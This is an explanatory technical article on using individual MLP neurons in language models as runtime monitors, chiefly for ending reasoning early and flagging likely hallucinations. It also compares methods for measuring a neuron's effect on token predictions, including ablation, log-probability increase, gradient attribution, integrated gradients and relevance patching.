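# Individual neurons as runtime monitors of language model behaviour

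## What a neuron is and what it means to monitor with one

A neuron in a language model is a number that the model computes for each token (a small piece of text) it processes. Even a small current model has several hundred thousand neurons, and some of them measurably change which token comes next. Neuron monitoring means reading a few chosen neurons while the model writes and acting on their values, for instance by ending the generation or flagging an answer as probably wrong. This requires access to the model's internals, so people who can use a model only through a company's API cannot do it.

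Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and they often keep checking after they have found the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NEAT*, describe a monitor that cuts this extra checking. They let a model solve 20 calibration problems, chose a small set of neurons that are active towards the end of the working, and stored the average pattern of those neurons' activity when the reasoning ended. On a new problem, their program reads the same neurons at every token and compares them with the stored pattern.

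One test problem asks for the angle between two lines in space. The model takes the dot product of the two direction vectors, gets 6 − 24 + 18 = 0, and concludes that the lines are perpendicular. At that point the similarity to the stored pattern is 0.48, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match in direction, and the monitor blocks words such as "Wait" and "However" that tend to start another round of doubt. The model checks its calculation once more, the similarity reaches 0.68, and the monitor ends the reasoning. The response takes 1,358 tokens. Without the monitor, the model takes 2,198 tokens and gives the same answer, 90 degrees.

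### From text to a prediction

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its probability, relative to every other token's, by $e$, or about 2.7. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the probability, where a rise from 1% to 10% is as large as a rise from 10% to 100%. This lets them detect an increase in a token's probability even when the token is still unlikely.

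The vocabulary also contains special tokens that don't represent words. In reasoning models, one of these, the end-of-thinking token, marks the end of the reasoning and the start of the answer. It has a logit at every step like any other token, so next-token prediction determines whether the model continues reasoning. Anything inside the model that raises this logit pushes it towards stopping.

Between the incoming token and the logits lies a stack of layers. The model first turns the token into a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each layer then adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the running total the residual stream. For layer $l$ it reads

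$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

where $a$ is the output of the attention part of the layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m$ is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token position separately. Many papers call the MLP a feed-forward network, or FFN. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into logits. Since the stream is a plain sum, one can ask what any single component put into it.

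### The neuron and its output vector

The MLP works in two stages. It first computes a long list of numbers from the residual stream and passes them through a nonlinear function. Each entry in the resulting list is a neuron, and its value at a given token is the neuron's activation. A second matrix, the down-projection, then converts the list back into a vector of the stream's size. Each column of that matrix belongs to one neuron and stays fixed once training ends, so the MLP's output is a sum over neurons:

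$$m = \sum_k c_k v_k$$

Here $c_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$ and $v_k$ is its output vector. Training fixes the vector, and the text determines how much of it the neuron adds. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers with 10,240 neurons each, which makes 348,160 such terms for every token.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) works out how one such term affects a prediction. Neuron $k$ adds $c_k (e_w \cdot v_k)$ to the logit of token $w$, where $e_w$ is the vector that the final matrix uses to compute that logit. If $e_w \cdot v_k$ is 0.5, an activation of 4 adds 2 to the logit and multiplies the token's weight in the softmax by $e^2$, about 7.4, while an activation of −4 divides it by the same factor. Whether the probability of $w$ rises also depends on what the neuron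 adds to the other logits.

Ranking the vocabulary by $e_w \cdot v_k$ gives a rough idea of what a neuron promotes. For one neuron in GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, the top tokens include "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "burgers". Many lists are less coherent. Geva and colleagues asked annotators to look for patterns in the top tokens of GPT-2's output vectors, and the annotators could connect 37% of these tokens with some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors.

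The formula covers only the direct route from a neuron to the logits. What a neuron in layer 5 adds to the stream is also input to every later layer, and those layers may amplify it, cancel it or turn it into something else. The formula also leaves out the model's rescaling of the stream. The direct route accounts for most of a neuron's effect in the last few layers but can be a poor guide to it in early layers.

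Monitors read neurons after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection because individual units have a special standing there. The nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately, so rotating the hidden activations would change the model's output. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour, so no single coordinate of the stream is special. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by looking for the smallest set of units that would account for a model's choice between singular and plural verbs. They needed about a hundred times fewer units when they used the activations before the down-projection than when they used the MLP's output after it.

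### Gated neurons and negative activations

Older models often used the nonlinearity ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a neuron's activation was either zero or positive. Most current models use a gated MLP. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) tested several gated designs, which have three weight matrices instead of two. They predicted missing text better than a standard MLP of the same size, though the paper doesn't explain why. One of them, SwiGLU, is now standard in open models. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 as models that use it.

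A SwiGLU neuron takes two readings of its input $x$, one with a gate vector $g$ and one with an input vector $u$, and multiplies them:

$$c = \mathrm{Swish}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, brings large negative ones close to zero, and keeps small negative ones slightly negative. If the gate reading is 3, an input reading of 2 gives an activation of about 5.7, and an input reading of −2 gives about −5.7. As Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, the same neuron can therefore add its output vector to the residual stream in one context and subtract it in another. A slightly negative gate reading gives a weak activation with the opposite sign to the input reading.

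The sign of a neuron's activation matters in practice to anyone building a monitor. A neuron at −5.7 changes the stream as strongly as the same neuron at 5.7, but in the opposite direction, and the two can cancel out in an average over many tokens. To handle this, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) counts every gated neuron as two features, one for each sign. There is also evidence that models use negative values in the inputs to the nonlinearity. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) clamped only the negative inputs of a small group of neurons, which damaged the models' grammar far more than doing the same to random neurons.

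Liu and colleagues write the MLP in the older two-matrix form, although Qwen 3, one of the model families they test, uses a gated MLP. The sum over neurons holds in either case, because gating changes how $c_k$ is computed but not $v_k$. With gating, however, $c_k$ can be large and negative as well as large and positive, so a description of a neuron as "active" should specify the sign.

### Other ways of reading a model

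Two other tools can be used for monitoring instead of single neurons. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether an answer is true. It needs labelled examples, and it may use all the activations or be restricted to a few. *H-Neurons* (2025) trains a sparse probe on the contributions of all neurons, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It associates the neurons that keep a nonzero weight with hallucination, meaning confident wrong answers.

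A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second model that rewrites the original model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It requires extra training, and its reconstruction is never exact, so the features leave out some of what the original model computes.

The usual argument for SAEs is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so a high activation has no single interpretation. Researchers now dispute how far this holds for a neuron's strongest activations.

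### Score, threshold and action

A monitor, as the word is used here, has three parts: a score computed from activations during generation, a threshold, and an action that follows when the score crosses it. In the geometry example the score is the similarity to the stored pattern. Above 0.6 the monitor ends the reasoning, and between 0.4 and 0.6 it only blocks the doubting words. (A further condition requires the neurons to be active enough overall.)

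Before reasoning models, Geva and colleagues used strongly active neurons to decide when to stop computing a single token's prediction. They skipped the remaining layers when the groups of neurons active at a layer resembled those they had seen after a prediction had settled. On a 16-layer model, this skipped a fifth of the layers on average, and the early prediction matched the full model's 94% of the time.

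A monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a real case. For an early-exit monitor, a false alarm stops the model before it has solved the problem, and a miss lets it continue after it has, which wastes tokens but usually leaves the answer intact. Moving the threshold makes one error less common and the other more common. Liu and colleagues tested their stopping rule by itself at several thresholds, using a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 mathematics problems. Without a monitor, the model got 92.2% right and used 3,743 tokens on average. With the threshold at 0.8 it got 92.8% right with 3,604 tokens, and at 0.6 it got 92.6% with 3,232. At 0.4 the average fell to 2,287 tokens and accuracy to 87.2%.

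Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search for hallucination neurons on Gemma 3 4B and obtained 0.974 on biomedical questions, 0.811 on general trivia and 0.628, not far above guessing, on questions that people had typed into a search engine.

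A detector with a high AUROC can still be a poor monitor. If only one answer in a hundred is a real case, a detector that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will raise more than five false alarms for each correct one. Checking at every token makes false alarms more likely. With a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand per token, and independent readings, a monitor would fire wrongly at least once in 95% of texts 3,000 tokens long. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring readings are similar, but an AUROC measured on one score per answer does not show how well a monitor performs when it checks thousands of times.

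### Cause, detection and localisation

Papers on neurons make three kinds of claim, often in the same sentence, that differ in strength and need separate evidence. A causal claim is that a neuron changes the model's prediction. A detection claim is that the neuron indicates a state of the model, such as having finished the problem or being about to answer wrongly. A localisation claim is that the state depends on this neuron in particular.

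Researchers can test whether a neuron influences a model's behaviour by changing its activation and observing the effect. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, fifty questions of the type "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied the activation of one neuron in layer 23 by factors between 0 and 2. In most of the examples, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas. This is evidence that the neuron affects the answer, and it doesn't depend on knowing what the neuron represents.

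Testing whether neurons detect a behaviour requires labelled cases that were not used to choose the neurons. Neurons can pass this test even if they have little causal effect on the behaviour. The trivia detector of Cavus and colleagues uses nine neurons and has an AUROC of 0.811. When they set those neurons to zero, the share of correct answers fell only from 49.6% to 47.2%. The change was statistically significant, but switching off the source of wrong answers would be expected to raise accuracy.

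Localisation is hardest to establish because a model may hold the same information in many places. Of the 22 hallucination neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected across their three question sets, 19 correlated strongly with neurons outside the selection. A slightly different run could have selected those other neurons instead and predicted hallucinations about as well.

Causes can also be redundant. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". They measured damage by KL divergence, which is zero when the altered next-token distribution is identical to the original and grows as the two differ. Removing all six neurons gave a median of 4.99, a drastic change. Keeping the six, plus four neurons that are active on almost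 any text, and removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the layers tested gave 0.053. Removing any one of the six did almost no harm, so the behaviour depends, at least within those layers, on the group rather than on any single neuron.

A monitor strictly needs only detection, so it doesn't matter if a dozen other neurons would have worked equally well. Evidence of cause is still useful, because a neuron that pushes towards the end-of-thinking token seems less likely to track the end of reasoning by accident in the calibration problems. Localisation matters when someone wants to switch a behaviour off at its source, or to argue that an inactive neuron proves the behaviour absent. Liu and colleagues choose their neurons partly by estimated causal effect and then use them as detectors. Random neurons from the same layers did clearly worse in their tests, so the choice matters, but that comparison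 doesn't show whether a different well-chosen set would also have worked.

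## Measuring how much a neuron affects a token prediction

Anyone who selects neurons because they push the model towards a certain token, such as the end-of-thinking token, needs a way to measure the push. The plainest way is to change the neuron's activation, let the model recompute everything that comes after it, and see what happens to the token's log probability. Researchers call the difference the neuron's total effect:

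$$\mathrm{TE}_k = \log p(w \mid x) - \log p(w \mid x,\; c_k \leftarrow \tilde c_k)$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $w$ is the token of interest, and $\tilde c_k$ is the value that replaces the neuron's activation $c_k$. If the result is positive, the neuron was raising the token's probability.

An exact measurement takes one run of the model per neuron, so covering Gemma 3 4B at a single token takes 348,160 runs. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion neuron activations in one 1,024-token prompt to the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Researchers therefore estimate the effects of most neurons and measure only a shortlist exactly. The estimates don't all measure the same thing, and some miss important neurons.

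### Total and direct effects

A neuron's direct effect is its effect on the logits that doesn't pass through later layers. Its total effect also includes how later layers respond to the neuron. To isolate the direct effect, researchers change only the neuron's contribution and hold the outputs of all later components at their original values.

A neuron's direct effect on a token prediction can differ greatly from its total effect. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023) distinguishes "value neurons" in deep layers, which write the answer token into the residual stream, from "query neurons" in shallow and middle layers, which activate the value neurons. A query neuron may write nothing that resembles the answer, so its direct effect can be close to zero. Yet intervening on 1,000 query neurons, or on 300 value neurons, significantly changed the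 models' predictions.

Even a neuron in the last layer can act indirectly, because the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons", which have unusually large output vectors but little direct effect on any logit. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss twice, once letting the divisor change and once holding it fixed. On 25,600 tokens of web text, the two measurements didn't differ significantly for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small. They differed a lot for six entropy neurons, and for some of the six, the direct effect, measured with the divisor fixed, was only a small fraction of the total.

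Entropy neurons write in directions that the final matrix maps to almost nothing. They increase the norm of the residual stream, which increases the divisor used to rescale it and shrinks all the logits together. The model becomes less confident, but its ranking of the tokens stays about the same. If a token's logit lead over the only other candidate shrinks from 5 to 4, its probability falls from 99.3% to 98.2%. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports this account with versions of GPT-2 that work without the rescaling. Ablating three entropy neurons barely changed the loss in those versions but changed it substantially in the original models.

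Anyone choosing neurons for a monitor can identify entropy neurons by measuring each candidate's effect on a few unrelated tokens. An entropy neuron may have a sizeable total effect on the end-of-thinking token when the model is about to produce it, but it would have a similar effect on any other token that the model favoured.

### What to put in the neuron's place

The total effect depends on the value that replaces the neuron's activation. Many studies use zero, which is simple and needs no data. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a component, and lists the alternatives: the component's average activation, its activation on a different input (resample ablation), or the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions (optimal ablation).

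Zero and mean ablation measure different things when a neuron is always somewhat active. If its average activation is 3 and its activation on the present text is 3.2, zero ablation removes 3.2 and mean ablation removes 0.2. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, for attention heads, that zero ablation removes both a component's average output and its variation, whereas mean ablation removes only the variation. A neuron that works as a constant offset will therefore look important only under zero ablation. The variation is more relevant to a monitor, which has to distinguish one moment from another.

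In many current models, it may matter little whether a neuron is ablated by setting its activation to zero or to its average. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used both methods to ablate the units most associated with each of several grammatical phenomena, then correlated the drops in accuracy from one method with those from the other. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 for Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations are very close to zero. It was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, whose averages are often well away from zero.

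The choice of replacement value matters more in tests that keep a few components and replace all the others. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the other components were replaced with zeros, 5% with averages and 3% with resampled values. When the few components were replaced instead, the choice of value changed the result by only seven percentage points.

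Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all of these replacements on one scale. They asked four models whether factual statements were true, and paired each statement with a false version that differed only in the fact asserted. If $m$ is the midpoint between a neuron's activations on the two versions and $\Delta$ is the second activation minus the first, then replacing the first with a value $v$ amounts to a dose of

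$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint between the two versions, and −1 gives it the activation from the other version. If a neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, setting it to zero is a dose of −3, well past the −1 that matches the false statement. For a neuron with activations of 2 and −2, zero is a dose of 0 and only removes the difference between the two statements. Setting activations to zero therefore disturbs some neurons much more than others, which makes their scores hard to compare.

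### When later neurons push back

Ablation can also understate the effect of a neuron's own output, because other components change their outputs when the neuron is removed. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Ahmad and colleagues found a single neuron in layer 18 that strongly influences the model's verdict. Giving it the activation from the opposite statement reduced the combined logit margin for correct verdicts from 7.78 to 3.67, a loss of 52.7%. Later neurons push the verdict in the opposite direction, even in the ordinary run. When the researchers weakened the layer 18 neuron's signal, this opposing effect weakened too, so the model kept part of its preference for the correct verdict.

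They describe the contribution of a later component $r$ with a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means the component opposes the central neuron's signal. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at doses in between, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. This is evidence against the idea that backup components switch on only after damage. The proportion of opposing components may differ among other components, because the researchers chose ones whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

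The total effect is still the right measure of how the prediction would change without the neuron, but it's a poor guide to how much the neuron contributed directly.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of two tokens, and a neuron in its last layer adds 1.5 to the target token's logit. Ignoring the final rescaling, if the target's logit is 1.0 without the neuron and the other token's is 2.0, the target's probability is $1/(1+e)$, or about 0.27. With the neuron, the target's logit is 2.5 and its probability is about 0.62. The neuron therefore raises the target's log probability by $\ln(0.62/0.27)$, or about 0.84. This is the neuron's exact total effect under zero ablation. It is also the direct effect, because there are no later layers through which the neuron could act indirectly.

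An estimate that takes less compute multiplies the neuron's contribution by the slope of the log probability at the current state. With two tokens, the slope with respect to the target's logit is $1-p$, which is 0.38 here. Multiplying 1.5 by 0.38 gives 0.57. This is too low because the curve flattens as the target becomes more likely, and this method uses the slope at the flatter end.

Suppose the target instead starts with a logit of 8.0, a lead of 6, and the same neuron again adds 1.5. The probability rises from 0.9975 to 0.9994, the log probability rises by 0.002, and the slope-based estimate is 0.0008. Both measures are now close to zero, although the neuron adds as much to the logit as before.

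With a full vocabulary the slope-based score has the same form. If a neuron adds $g_v$ to the logit of each token $v$, its score for token $w$ is

$$(1 - p_w)\,(g_w - \bar g)$$

where $\bar g$ is the average of what it adds to the other tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The first factor is the same for every neuron at that step. The model's certainty therefore doesn't alter the ranking of neurons within one step, but it does alter the size of their scores. In an average over many texts, the texts where the model was unsure will dominate, and a fixed cut-off will pass many neurons at an uncertain step and almost none at a certain one.

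When the model is nearly certain of a token, removing neurons one at a time also understates the effect of neurons that act together. Suppose that four neurons each add 1.5 to the target's logit lead, producing the whole lead of 6. Removing any one of them lowers the target's log probability by less than 0.01, and the four individual effects add up to 0.03. Removing all four lowers it by 0.69. The softmax alone produces this gap, without any compensation by later layers.

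A reasoning model may already be close to certain when it writes the end-of-thinking token, so this step can be a poor place to measure how strongly individual neurons promote that token. One could instead measure at a step where stopping is likely but not certain, or replace the log probability with the difference between the token's logit and that of a rival token. The logit difference gives the neuron in the example a score of 1.5 in both cases. However, as Kramár and colleagues note, someone has to choose the rival token, and the choice may not mean much when several continuations are plausible.

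The change in the target token's logit isn't enough to measure a neuron's effect on that token's probability, which also depends on the other tokens' logits. Yu and Ananiadou illustrate this with four tokens whose logits are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Adding 3, 1, 1 and 1 to these logits raises the first token's probability from 0.03 to 0.20. Adding 6, 4, 4 and 4 instead gives the same probability, even though the first token's logit rises twice as much.

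### Log-probability increase

Yu and Ananiadou estimate a neuron's direct effect with a score that they call log probability increase. For neuron $k$ in layer $l$ it is

$$\mathrm{Imp}_k = \log p(w \mid h^{l-1} + a^l + c_k v_k) - \log p(w \mid h^{l-1} + a^l)$$

The sum $h^{l-1} + a^l$ is the residual stream just before the layer's MLP adds its output. Computing the score involves multiplying this vector by the final output matrix and converting the result into probabilities over the vocabulary, first without the neuron's contribution and then with it. This calculation skips all later layers, and the formula has no term for the final rescaling. It needs one forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) and then a softmax over the vocabulary for each neuron.

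Reading a middle layer through the output vocabulary only makes sense if the residual stream already represents the prediction in the form that the final matrix decodes, which is more plausible in late layers. In Llama 7B, the score selected neurons from layers 17 to 31, in the second half of the model. Using the increase in plain probability instead selected neurons only from layers 23 to 31. The plain version favours neurons that act after the token has become likely, because raising a token from 10% to 100% adds ninety percentage points, while raising it from 0.1% to 1% adds less than one.

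Saturation also affects this measure. When a layer's provisional prediction already strongly favours the token, neurons in that layer have less room to raise its log probability. This effect varies by layer, so unlike the common factor in the gradient score, it can change the ranking of neurons within one step.

Yu and Ananiadou compared log-probability increase with seven other scores that also need no gradients. They took questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months, used each score to pick ten MLP neurons per question, and set those neurons' parameters to zero. Across 3,141 questions to Llama 7B, picking neurons by log-probability increase cut the correct answer's average probability from 21.5% to 9.2%. Picking them by the probability that each neuron's output alone assigns to the answer cut it to 10.8%. Picking the neurons with the largest activations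 raised it slightly, to 22.9%; strongly active neurons often promote other tokens.

Liu and colleagues use this score to find candidate exit neurons. They compute it for the end-of-thinking token at the step where the model closes its reasoning, and keep the neurons with the highest positive scores. The causal part of their selection therefore estimates direct effects, so it can miss a neuron that ends the reasoning by activating other neurons.

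### Activation times gradient

A gradient estimate can include the later layers. After an ordinary forward pass, a backward pass computes how fast the log probability would change with a small change in each activation. Multiplying this slope by the activation estimates the effect of setting the neuron to zero:

$$A_k = c_k \, \frac{\partial \log p(w \mid x)}{\partial c_k}$$

For a different replacement value $\tilde c_k$, the factor $c_k$ becomes $c_k - \tilde c_k$. Researchers call this version attribution patching when the replacement comes from a second prompt. One backward pass computes the slopes for every neuron in the model. The slopes account for every route from a neuron to the output, so the product estimates the total effect, but the method treats everything between the neuron and the output as linear. Log-probability increase calculates the softmax exactly but ignores the layers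 in between.

Shilov and colleagues rank neurons by the absolute value of this product, so neurons that suppress the token appear alongside those that promote it. Someone looking for neurons that push towards stopping would need to keep the sign.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients reduces the error by averaging the slope along the way from the replacement value to the actual activation. With $m$ for the quantity under study, such as a log probability or a logit difference, the score is

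$$\mathrm{IG}_k = (c_k - \tilde c_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial c_k}\bigg|_{\,c_k = \tilde c_k + \alpha (c_k - \tilde c_k)} d\alpha$$

In the worked example, the slope falls from 0.73 to 0.38 as the neuron's contribution grows. Using the average slope at ten points gives a score of 0.81. The true effect is 0.84, and the single-slope estimate is 0.57.

For a single neuron, the integral equals the exact effect of ablation but takes more work to compute than ablating the neuron. The method saves time only when many neurons move from their replacement values together and share the same passes, and then each neuron's score also depends on the values of the others. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate that a separate calculation for each attention head takes about 25 GPU-days per task in models of 8 billion parameters or more.

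Dai and colleagues (2022) used integrated gradients to look for "knowledge neurons", neurons they associated with particular facts. They applied the method to the probability of the correct answer, so in the worked example the score would approach 0.35, the difference between 0.62 and 0.27. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) applies the same score to grammar. It keeps neurons that reach at least 20% of the maximum score in at least 70% of the prompts, then adjusts the 70% threshold until between two and five neurons remain. A count of "five neurons for this behaviour" from a procedure like this partly reflects the researchers' target.

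### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the single backward pass but changes the rules for it. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaced the ordinary gradient with coefficients from an older technique for explaining neural networks, called layer-wise relevance propagation. Arora and colleagues developed the method independently at about the same time and were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons. In the form they use,

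$$\mathrm{RelP}_k = (c_k - \tilde c_k)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{replacement}}}{\partial c_k}$$

The forward pass is unchanged. In the backward pass, the method treats several quantities as constants, with the values they had on this particular text:

- the divisor in each rescaling step
- the attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes
- the factor by which the MLP's nonlinearity scales its input (Swish multiplies its input $z$ by a number between 0 and 1, and RelP freezes that number)

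The remaining computation is linear except for the multiplication inside gated MLPs, where RelP halves the gradient. In the earlier example of a gated neuron, the gate reading was 3, the input reading was 2, and the activation was 5.7. With the Swish factor frozen, multiplying each reading by its gradient gives 5.7 for the gate and 5.7 for the input. The total is 11.4, which counts the activation twice, and halving the gradients brings it back to 5.7. Without the halving, a neuron's score would double each time its influence passed through a later MLP.

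Because RelP holds the rescaling divisor constant, it removes the route through which entropy neurons work and should give them scores near zero. That may suit someone who wants neurons specific to one token, but it's a large error for anyone estimating total effect. RelP's rules don't freeze the softmax that produces the final probabilities, so if $m$ is a log probability, RelP gives the same 0.57 as activation times gradient in the worked example, and almost nothing when the model is certain. Arora and colleagues avoid this by attributing logits or logit differences.

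| Method | Routes included | Cost for all neurons | Score in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ablation | All | One forward pass per neuron | 0.84 |
| Log-probability increase | Direct only | One forward pass, plus one softmax per neuron | 0.84 |
| Activation times gradient | All, as a straight line | One forward and one backward pass | 0.57 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | All | Ten forward and ten backward passes, with neurons moved together | 0.81 |
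| RelP on log probability | All except frozen ones | One forward and one backward pass | 0.57 |

The costs are for one text with zero as the replacement value. Replacement values from a second prompt need another forward pass.

### How the estimates compare

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked RelP against exact patching on 100 pairs of sentences like "Then, Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Anna". For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Each estimated effect is a sum over a whole MLP output, so these correlations don't show how well either method ranks single neurons.

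Arora and colleagues tested neurons directly, on the choice between singular and plural verbs in Llama 3.1 8B. They chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested the selection on 40 more. One test keeps the selected neurons, sets the others to their average values, and measures how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remains. A second test sets the selected neurons to their averages instead, to see whether the preference disappears. Choosing neurons with RelP, which took one backward pass, worked better in almost every setting than using integrated gradients, which took ten. With about 200 neurons, RelP came close to perfect on both tests. It also did better when the sentences were not paired, and when neurons were set to zero instead of their averages.

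RelP's advantage over the plain gradient is less clear. On a public benchmark where the units are attention heads and whole MLPs, Arora and colleagues report an average error of 0.08 for both RelP and ordinary attribution patching, and 0.10 and 0.16 for two versions of integrated gradients. Their main test on neurons compares RelP only with integrated gradients, so it doesn't show whether RelP's extra rules beat a simple activation-times-gradient score for neurons.

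Shilov and colleagues compared how useful eight scores are for finding groups of neurons that explain a prediction. For each score, they took the top five neurons per layer on each of about a million prompts, grouped neurons that often appeared together, and tested the groups on 852,263 other prompts. A group explains a prompt if, in at least one layer, removing it disrupts the prediction and keeping it preserves the prediction.

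| Score used to select neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient, for the model's top token | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation times gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation times gradient, for the token that actually came next | 8.88% |
| Activation times gradient, for the top token's lead over the second | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation times length of the output vector | 2.74% |
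| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation | 2.53% |
| Groups with their neurons shuffled | 2.91% |

Neurons that Shilov and colleagues selected for activation size alone did no better than shuffled groups. This agrees with Yu and Ananiadou's result, which came from different models and a different test, and it counts strongly against choosing a monitor's neurons for high activation alone. Measuring a neuron's effect requires both the gradient, which shows how sensitive the prediction is to the neuron, and the activation, which shows how strongly the neuron responds to the present text.

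The differences among the top four scores are small. The top token's lead over the second doesn't saturate when the model is certain, yet it did slightly worse than the log probability. This fits the algebra of the worked example, because the researchers ranked neurons within each prompt and the common factor doesn't change that ranking. Their tests also use zero ablation, which may favour scores that estimate the effect of setting a neuron to zero. The comparison doesn't include RelP, integrated gradients or log-probability increase.

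A second check used 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that Feucht and colleagues (2026) had already found to carry out base-10 addition. They had used a slower method that looks for the directions in which the model represents the result. Shilov and colleagues took the 40 neurons with the highest average scores, out of 14,336 in that layer, on 256 prompts of each type. They recovered 17 of the 28 relevant neurons for plain addition (60.7%), 20 of 26 for questions about hours (76.9%), 13 of 16 for months (81.3%) and 14 of 15 for weekdays (93.3%). A random choice of 40 would probably include none. However, the top 40 missed 11 addition neurons, and the check doesn't establish whether the other neurons in the top 40 affect the answer or only score highly.

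### What gradient scores miss

A gradient score can rank an unimportant neuron too high, but an exact ablation of the shortlisted neurons will reveal that error. Ablation won't reveal an important neuron that was ranked too low, because that neuron never reaches the shortlist. Kramár and colleagues therefore concentrated on this second kind of error and found two common causes.

The first problem is saturation inside the model. When an attention head gives nearly all its weight to one token, a small change in its inputs hardly moves the weights, so the gradient is almost zero even though a larger change could redirect the head completely. Kramár and colleagues solve this for the inputs to attention by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only from there on. A neuron whose influence passes through a saturated head in a later layer has the same problem.

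The second problem is that a neuron's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the token's log probability by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a true total of 0.1. If the straight-line approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.0 minus 0.99, or 0.01, which is 90% too low.

Kramár and colleagues address cancellation with GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recomputes the score each time, and averages the absolute values, so that in some versions the two routes don't cancel. This takes one backward pass per layer. On a prompt about cities and countries in Pythia 12B, an open research model, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the most important neurons that the plain gradient had missed. Two of these neurons had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total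 effects, a sign of heavy cancellation. Averaging over many prompts reduced the benefit, because a neuron's effects often cancel on one prompt but not on another.

More recent work traces most of the remaining error to the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang write the error as a term that depends on the curvature of the output, plus a smaller remainder:

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

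Here $\Delta$ is the true effect, $\hat\Delta$ the gradient estimate, $\delta$ the change in the activation, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. In the worked example, removing the neuron sets $\delta$ to −1.5, and adding the curvature term raises the estimate from 0.57 to 0.83, close to the true effect of 0.84.

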